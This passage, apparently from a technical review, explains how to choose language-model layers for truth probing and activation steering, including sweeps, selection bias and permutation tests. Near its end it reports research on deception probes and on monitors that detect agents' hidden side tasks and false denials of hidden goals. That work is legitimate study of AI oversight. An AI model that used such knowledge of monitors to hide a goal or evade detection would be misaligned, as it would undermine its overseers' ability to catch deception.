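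Reading also transferred between models better than steering did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text, then used them to transfer truthfulness directions. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target model's above-chance AUROC, but the transferred mean differences kept only 44 to 69 percent of its steering effect. AUROC compresses differences near its maximum, which inflates the probes' percentages, but the probes still retained more in all six truthfulness pairs on a measure without this problem. The maps fit the TruthfulQA texts poorly, so they may account for some of the lost steering effect.

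### From probe accuracy to a steering layer

An early steering method used probes to decide where to intervene. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. They trained a separate probe on each head of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA. Many heads were at chance, while the best, in layer 14, reached 83.3 percent on validation data. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by this accuracy and shifted the outputs of the top K while the model wrote its answer. Each shift was

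α · σ · θ

where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the strength. They set K and α by a sweep over measured results. The method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent, at some cost in helpfulness when the push was strong.

Li and colleagues used probe accuracy to choose the heads but not the direction. They compared steering along the probe's weights, the mean difference and the direction found by Contrast-Consistent Search, and the mean difference worked best by a wide margin, according to Bajwa and Poesio (2026) in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

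Choosing whole layers by probe accuracy works less well, because many layers have similar probe accuracy but differ in how well steering works. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their measurements at ten depths, using the same layer for reading and steering each time.

| Depth fraction | Llama, reading | Llama, steering | Qwen, reading | Qwen, steering | Gemma, reading | Gemma, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
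| 0.125 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.874 | 0.063 | 0.821 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.916 | 0.196 | 0.894 | 0.125 |
| 0.3125 | 0.946 | **0.455** | 0.932 | 0.269 | 0.927 | 0.246 |
| 0.375 | 0.958 | 0.427 | 0.938 | 0.308 | 0.947 | 0.368 |
| 0.4375 | **0.960** | 0.333 | 0.961 | **0.600** | 0.968 | **0.561** |
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.194 | **0.966** | 0.562 | **0.971** | 0.381 |
| 0.5625 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.965 | 0.289 | 0.964 | 0.046 |
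| 0.625 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.961 | 0.121 | 0.959 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | 0.939 | 0.041 | 0.955 | 0.096 | 0.953 | 0.030 |
| 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.945 | 0.136 | 0.949 | 0.033 |

*Truthfulness at ten depths, from Sadeghi and Becker. Reading is the AUROC of the best direction in the family. Steering is the change in answer margin along the mean difference. The best value in each column is in bold.*

In all three models, steering works best at a slightly earlier layer than the one where probes are most accurate. The effect of steering then falls sharply in later layers, while probe accuracy barely drops. Late layers apparently carry information that the model has already used.

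The steering values are not directly comparable between layers, because each layer has its own allowance for side effects. Sadeghi and Becker set each allowance to the side effect that the mean difference produces when the push is a tenth of the activation vector's length (a hundredth in Gemma). The same relative push disturbs the output more at some layers than at others. In Llama, the allowance for truthfulness rises from 0.0004 at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28, so the steering value for layer 28 comes from a much larger disturbance than the value for layer 4.

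For small pushes, the effect grows roughly with the square root of the side effect. This makes it possible to adjust the value for layer 28 to the allowance of layer 14, which is 0.0013:

0.011 × √(0.0013 / 0.0062) ≈ 0.005

The corresponding value at layer 14 is 0.333, so the unequal allowances do not explain the collapse in late layers. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, layer 10's lead over layer 14 would disappear if its allowance were about 1.9 times as large.

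All directions at a given layer have the same allowance, so comparing them is fair. Sadeghi and Becker predicted that the best steering directions would lie at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions do. They counted every direction within one standard error of the top as "best". The prediction held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer the model at all.

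This is strong evidence for the ordering in these three models, but the 60 combinations are not independent tests, because neighboring layers carry much of the same information. At some layers, the steering effects are also so close to zero that the order of the directions means little.

### How far a fixed depth goes

Sadeghi and Becker had chosen the depth of 0.44 in advance, and the sweep across layers supports that choice for reading concepts from the model. Averaged over three concepts (truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model can answer a trivia question correctly), the AUROC at this depth was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. The exact fraction isn't special, though, because half depth would have come within about 0.001 by the same averages.

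A fixed depth works here because the reading curves are flat, unlike the steering curves. Moving from a depth of 0.44 to 0.56 changes the truthfulness AUROC by less than 0.01 in each model, but it reduces the steering effect by about 65 percent in Llama, 52 percent in Qwen and 92 percent in Gemma. Someone who steers at a layer copied from a probing paper could get almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the direction.

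The rule is also less reliable for other kinds of statement. This sweep tested probes on new questions from the dataset they were trained on. In the same Llama model, Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in much later layers for sums than for simple facts, and that transfer to negated statements changes sharply before the middle layers. A depth of 0.44 is a reasonable first guess for in-domain probing of simple facts, but a test of transfer needs to cover more than one layer.

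### Choosing the steering layer by its effect

Bajwa and Poesio chose the reading and steering layers separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, they used instruction pairs like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained mean-difference probes at all 32 layers and chose layer 12, the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. To choose where to steer, they added each layer's mean difference to honest transcripts and asked the model whether the assistant was being deceptive. They chose layers 11 to 15, the five consecutive layers with the highest total NIE.

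The agreement between the two choices for deception says little. The AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20 and exactly 1 at both layer 12 and layer 13, so a rule for breaking ties picked layer 12. A probe can also succeed on these pairs just by detecting the instruction. For the other behaviors, the choices were far apart:

| Behavior | Layer read | Layers steered |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
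| Recognizing high-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

*Layers chosen by Bajwa and Poesio in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.*

The steering test may favor early layers because Bajwa and Poesio steer only the transcript tokens, and the model gives its verdict several tokens later. As with patching, a change to the transcript tokens has little effect in layers after the later tokens have copied the relevant information.

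A layer that changes the model's verdict on a transcript may not change what the model writes. On two new deception datasets, steering along the mean difference raised the NIE, to 0.35 on one of them at the strongest setting. But when the model wrote its own replies, steering shifted their deceptiveness by at most 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10, as rated by another language model. For sycophancy, one setting gave an NIE of −0.53, while the sycophancy rating rose from about 1 to 9.71 and the replies became much less coherent. The ratings are rough because each is an average over only 24 replies, but they are a reason to choose a layer by the kind of output one wants to change.

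Studies outside truth probing also report that reading and steering work best at different layers. In three multimodal models, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found the best reading layers at relative depths from 0.29 to 1.00, but the best steering layers only between 0.48 and 0.74. It proposes that steering needs a layer where the information is already readable, with enough layers after it to act on that information. This is plausible, but in one of the models the best steering layer came nine layers later than this rule predicted.

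The layer where a probe is most accurate is sometimes close to the layer where steering works best. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech models. In one test on HuBERT, the rank correlation between the two was 0.64, with the best probe at layer 13 and the best steering at layer 12. In one test on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, the correlation was only 0.004, with the best probe at layer 9 and the best steering at layer 23.

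Steering a model at several layers can work when steering it at one layer fails. *Stories in Space* (2026) added a probe's weights at a single layer, chosen because probes did well there, and the effect vanished within a few layers. Adding them over a range of layers made the effect last to the output. The paper attributes the fading to later layers undoing the change. The probe's weights may also have been a poor steering direction, and the effect of adding the mean difference might have lasted longer.

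### Cheaper ways to find a steering layer

Measuring the effect at every layer takes many runs, because each combination of layer and strength needs its own set. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the search using only the activations from which they computed the mean difference. At each layer, they calculated d′ along the mean difference, the same measure of separation that Laubrock used for negated statements. They tested this method on five behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each.

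On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83 percent of the improvement at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ recovered 97 percent. This took 15 runs for each behavior, compared with 110 for a full sweep of 22 layers at five strengths. When the models wrote longer answers, the top three layers recovered a median of 90 to 100 percent, depending on which tokens supplied the direction.

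This need not conflict with the evidence that reading is a poor guide to steering, because d′ measures separation along the direction used for steering, while a trained probe can use any direction. Because d′ also keeps rising after AUROC reaches its ceiling, it can rank layers whose AUROCs look identical.

A layer with a low d′ can still be good for steering. In Gemma-3-12B, Sadeghi and Becker measured the mean difference's largest effect on truthfulness at a layer where its AUROC was 0.596, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.34. The method of Hundia and colleagues also fell furthest short on hallucination, the behavior closest to truth in their set. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering accuracy on hallucination rose from 0.36 to 0.48 at the top-ranked layer and to 0.66 with the top three, but the best layer in the full sweep reached 0.80.

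Hundia and colleagues describe another shortcut, by Billa, which predicts the best steering layer by converting intermediate activations into word predictions. It requires a single known correct token, so it could work for TRUE or FALSE verdicts but not for open-ended answers.

Neither method chooses a different layer for each input, but Hundia and colleagues tested whether an input's position along the mean difference predicts if steering will succeed on it. It did for multiple-choice datasets with a high d′, but the results for longer answers were inconsistent.

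## Running a layer sweep on a new model

Sweeping probes across the layers takes one run of the model per statement, but finding a steering layer takes many runs. This section uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an example, as if nobody had probed it before. Poulis and colleagues list it with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per vector and 7.8 billion parameters.

### Choosing the statements

A useful sweep needs statements that can reveal whether a probe relies on shortcuts. The datasets from Poulis and colleagues and from Marks and Tegmark would be enough for a first look.

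| Statements | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,594 | Training and the in-domain curve |
| Negated cities | 1,594 | Transfer in the first sweep, training in the second |
| Spanish words, with and without "not" | 708 | Transfer to a new topic |
| One-step sums | 1,000 | Transfer to answers the model has to compute |

Keep all statements about one city in the same split, so that a probe can't rely on facts it saw in training.

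Every statement should also end in the same token. If that token is a period, its vector before the first layer is identical for all statements, and the AUROC there has to be exactly 0.5. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, statements without the period ended in the answer itself, and the AUROC before the first layer averaged 0.534 over six models because the probe could use the identity of that word. Some tokenizers merge a closing quotation mark with the period, so it is worth checking the last token of the Spanish statements.

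### Caching the activations and fitting the probes

A layer sweep runs the model once on each statement and saves each layer's output vector at the period that ends the statement. In 16-bit numbers, one vector takes 8,192 bytes, so the vectors from all 32 layers take about 262 kilobytes per statement, or 1.3 gigabytes for all 4,896 statements. Saving the vectors for every token, at about 12 tokens per statement, would take 15 gigabytes.

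A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is 15.6 billion operations per token for this model, or about 9 × 10¹⁴ for 59,000 tokens. A graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about nine seconds, and loading the model's weights could easily take longer.

Saving each vector at the exact point where a later intervention will change it avoids two errors. The first is choosing the wrong layer, because common software returns 33 vectors per token for a 32-layer model, starting with the embedding. The second is using the last vector the software returns, which may differ from the one the intervention changes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes this problem in Pythia, where the software returned the final vector after a normalization step, but the intervention changed the vector before that step.

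The next step is to fit one probe per layer. Poulis and colleagues train each probe for 1,000 steps. If every step uses all 1,116 training statements, the 32 probes together take about 6 × 10¹¹ operations, as much as running the model on three more statements, so testing only every fourth layer would save almost no computation.

It helps to divide each layer's activations by their overall standard deviation before fitting, so that a penalty on large weights has a similar effect across models and layers. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Without rescaling, a penalty that is strong in one model can be negligible in another. The scale also tends to change with depth, so the same penalty can favor some layers of a model over others.

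### Plotting two sweeps

Run the sweep twice, first with probes trained only on affirmative city statements, then with probes trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated ones. For each sweep, plot the AUROC on every set against layer number.

The first plot should match Poulis and colleagues' results, including the inverted scores on negated cities in layers 4 to 10. The second plot provides the missing test of whether the early layers already have a usable general truth direction.

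Each probe's sign should be set on the training data and kept fixed during testing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports Fabien Roger's finding that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC if the experimenter is allowed to flip their signs. Even with no signal, flipping every probe that scores below 0.5 on a test set of 50 true and 50 false statements raises the average AUROC to about 0.55. Flipping probes this way would also hide the inversion that the sweep should reveal.

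### Why the best layer's score is too high

Suppose that no layer contains any information about truth. With n₁ true and n₀ false test statements, the AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀))

With 50 true and 50 false statements, the score of a layer that carries no information about truth has a standard deviation of 0.058. The largest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 such layers would score about 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62, which could be mistaken for a weak truth direction. With 239 statements of each kind, as in Poulis and colleagues' test set for cities, the standard deviation is 0.026 and the best layer averages 0.555.

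Errors at different layers are correlated because the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next. A statement that gets a misleadingly high score at layer 14 probably gets one at layer 15 too. The error at each layer can be split into a part that all layers share and a part of its own. The shared part moves the whole curve up or down, so only the separate parts can change which layer scores highest. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of r, the expected excess is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the errors were independent.

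| Test statements | Independent layers | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 true, 50 false | 0.620 | 0.585 | 0.538 |
| 239 true, 239 false | 0.555 | 0.539 | 0.517 |

*Average AUROC of the best of 32 layers when none contains any signal.*

Vicidomini measured this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B with 45 pairs of statements and 29 layers, including the embedding. With scrambled labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588. Independent layers would have given about 0.62, and a correlation of 0.5 between layers would explain the difference. The comparison is rough because neighboring layers are more alike than distant ones and his statements come in matched pairs.

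The excess grows with each further choice. Four token positions and three kinds of probe at each of 32 layers make 384 combinations. If their scores were independent, the best would average 0.67 on 100 test statements. Small validation sets have the same problem. Natarajan and colleagues picked the deception probe that did best on average across three datasets, using 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples from each. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.9 on each dataset, its average over three samples of this size has a standard deviation of about 0.026. Probes tested on the same examples share part of that error, but a ranking based on differences of one or two hundredths would still be unreliable.

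Choosing layers with the same data used for scoring inflates the score less when the signal is strong. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) tested hallucination probes with ordinary cross-validation and with a nested version that chooses layers without the scoring data. The ordinary version overstated the AUROC by at most 0.010. Selection bias is therefore a minor issue for city statements in an 8-billion-parameter model, but it could account for an entire result when the model is small, the task is hard and the test set has only a hundred items.

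### Repeating the whole choice with scrambled labels

A permutation test takes the correlation between layers into account without anyone having to estimate it. Vicidomini's version works like this:

1. Run the full sweep and record the highest held-out AUROC over all layers, A_obs.
2. For each pair of statements, swap the labels "true" and "false" with probability one half.
3. Repeat the entire sweep with these labels, including the choice of the best layer, and record its score.
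4. Do steps 2 and 3 B times and compute

p = (1 + number of scrambled scores ≥ A_obs) / (B + 1)

The third step matters most because scrambling the labels only at the best-scoring layer would compare the best of 29 scores with a typical single score, and too many sweeps with no real signal would look significant.

Vicidomini's sweep reached 0.938. With B = 200, no scrambled sweep reached that value, and 95 percent stayed below 0.664. This gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest value possible with 200 repetitions. For the Llama sweep, 200 repetitions would take about 10¹⁴ operations, fewer than caching the activations took. If the data include negated statements, their labels have to flip together with those of the affirmative statements about the same city. Otherwise a statement and its negation could get the same label, which doesn't happen in the real data.

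A low p-value means that some layer predicts the labels better than chance. It can't show that the layer is the right one or that the probe detects truth. A probe that detects an instruction to be dishonest would produce a low p-value just as easily.

### Choosing on one split and reporting on another

Measuring how good the chosen layer is requires data that wasn't used to choose it. In the worked example, a researcher could choose the layer using half of the Spanish words and report its score on the other half.

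Sadeghi and Becker did this for truthfulness and sentiment, using two held-out splits. The best layer changed only for sentiment in Llama, where it moved from layer 14 to layer 16 with a difference of 0.002. They split TruthfulQA by question because each question has about seven answers, and they warn that treating those answers as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

With curves this flat, which layer scores highest is not very informative. It is better to resample the facts many times, redraw the curve each time, and report the range of layers that score highest across the resamples. Someone who needs a single layer can then take one from the middle of that range.

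### The earliest informative layer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues proposed a rule for picking one layer from a flat curve in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. A layer counts as informative if its in-domain validation score satisfies

AUROC(layer) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

The rule selects the earliest layer whose score reaches a threshold based on the highest score. If the highest score is 1, the threshold is 0.975, and if it is 0.82, the threshold is 0.804. If no layer qualifies, which can only happen if every layer scores below 0.5, the rule selects the middle layer.

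The case for an early layer comes from their fine-tuned models, which err when the prompt mentions "Bob" but not when it mentions "Alice". Probes trained on Alice's prompts usually kept tracking the correct answer on Bob's prompts in the middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes tracked the model's wrong output. Both kinds of probe can score equally well on Alice's prompts, so validation scores can't distinguish them.

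At the layers this rule chose, the best method trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. Probes fitted directly to Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and probes fitted directly to correct labels scored 0.87.

The rule works badly when a probe can use a shortcut in early layers. For affirmative city statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it would pick a layer around 4, where the probe ranks negated statements backwards. It would not have helped von Klinski and colleagues either, because it never picks a later layer than the rule they used, which led them to layers 4 and 5.

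For truthfulness, the rule selects layers at or near those where steering worked best. Applied to the ten depths that Sadeghi and Becker tested, it selects layer 10 in Llama and layer 14 in Qwen, which were the best layers for steering. In Gemma, it selects layer 18 or 21, depending on rounding, and steering worked best at layer 21. But for sentiment in Llama, it selects layer 8, while steering was strongest at layer 28. The agreement for truthfulness may be a coincidence, so it would be unwise to use the rule for steering without testing it first.

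### Testing the layer by intervention

You can test whether the model uses the direction by adding the mean difference to the vectors over the end of a statement and recording how far log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) moves. The mean difference should come from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so that the polarity-sensitive part cancels. Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much any change of that size would affect the answer, and adding the mean difference to neutral text shows the side effects.

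Trying every second layer at five strengths on 200 statements takes 16,000 runs. If the prompts have 60 tokens because they include solved examples, these runs take about 16 times as much computation as caching the activations. That is still only a few minutes of computation for one-word verdicts, but scoring long written answers would take far longer. Restricting the search to the three layers with the largest separation along the mean difference, as Hundia and colleagues did, reduces the number of runs to 3,000.

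Steering results also need a second split. At layer 14 of Llama, Sadeghi and Becker chose the direction with the largest effect on truthfulness in the first split, where it outperformed the mean difference. This apparent advantage disappeared in the second split, where the chosen direction had an effect of 0.310, compared with 0.312 for the mean difference.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it needs | What it answers | How it fails |
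|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Prompt pairs that differ at one point, and a model that can answer them | Where does the answer depend on this vector? | Depends on the prompt and the measure |
| Variance ratio | Labels, but no probe | Where do the class averages differ most for their spread? | Misses directions with little variance |
| Highest validation score | Labels and a probe per layer | Where does the probe do best on familiar data? | Flat curves and shortcuts |
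| Earliest informative layer | The same | Where does the probe first come close to its best? | Early shortcuts |
| Transfer score | Labeled statements of another kind | Where does the probe carry over to that kind? | A third kind may favor another layer |
| Fixed depth | Nothing | Which layer usually works? | Unsuitable for sums and for some models |
| Steering effect | Many runs per layer | Where does a push change the output? | Side effects; often a different layer from the best one for reading |

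*Rules for choosing a layer.*

All four kinds of probe that Adarsh and colleagues tested worked well in the middle layers, which supports probing at a fixed depth by default for simple facts. But the best layers varied so much across the 14 models Vicidomini studied that he concludes truth can't be located at any fixed depth.

For a detector that will be used on unfamiliar statements, the transfer score is the most useful rule in the table because it measures how well the probe generalizes to them. But once a set of negated statements has been used to choose the layer, the score on those statements is a validation score, and showing that the probe generalizes requires testing it on another kind of statement.

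### Combining layers

Someone who only wants a good detector may not need to choose. The simplest alternative is to average the scores of probes from several layers, after putting the scores on a common scale. Suppose each of K probes separates the classes by d′, and their errors have a correlation of r. The average then has a separation of

d′ / √(r + (1 − r)/K)

Combining probes from neighboring layers often helps only a little, because those layers carry much of the same information. For example, averaging five probes that each have a d′ of 1.5 (an AUROC of 0.86) raises the AUROC to 0.91 if the correlation r between their noise is 0.5, but only to 0.87 if r is 0.9.

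Vicidomini's results fit this. He tried three ways of combining all the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One lowered the AUROC from 0.938 to 0.923 on 45 pairs of familiar facts. The other two raised it from 0.627 to 0.642 and 0.646 on a harder mixture of datasets.

Combining layers can be worthwhile even for a small gain if it also removes the risk of picking a bad layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* tests LayerMix, which uses cross-validation to choose five layers to combine. LayerMix consistently matched or beat the best single layer, even though that layer was picked with hindsight. Using three or seven layers instead of five changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. Every fixed rule for picking layers did worse than LayerMix. Ranking layers by Cohen's d, a measure of separation much like d′, selected scattered layers instead of the neighboring ones where the classes were furthest apart.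 These tests concern hallucinations in generated answers, so the size of the benefit may differ for supplied statements.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) choose layers without using validation data. They read six layers, spaced evenly from 30 to 90 percent of the model's depth. For their simplest detectors, they train one probe per layer and average those whose training loss is below 0.6. Guessing on balanced data gives a loss of 0.69, so this drops only layers where the probe learned very little. A larger detector, the axial probe, is a small transformer that takes in all six layers and many tokens at once.

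Hollinsworth and colleagues' strongest probe detected hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a test for AI agents, with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The axial probe also separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, in a kind of test where Cooney and colleagues' single-layer probes had mostly failed. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained on about 153,000 varied transcripts. Better data could explain much of the improvement, so these results don't show that a single layer would have been inadequate.

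Combining probes from several layers can replace choosing a single layer, but only if the probes agree on the statements that matter. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities has a very low training loss at layer 4, so a cutoff on the loss would keep it. Its inverted scores on negated statements would then partly cancel the correct scores from later layers. Starting at 30 percent of the depth would exclude layers 4 to 9, but not layer 10, where the scores are still inverted. Training on both affirmative and negated statements is a more reliable fix than averaging.

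Disagreement between layers can be informative. Mallen and colleagues listed each question's probe outputs across all layers and measured how far each list lay from those for Alice's easy questions, allowing for the usual correlations between layers. With supervised probes, this distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94, without using any examples of errors. The distance can show that the model is processing a question unusually, but not whether a particular answer is true.
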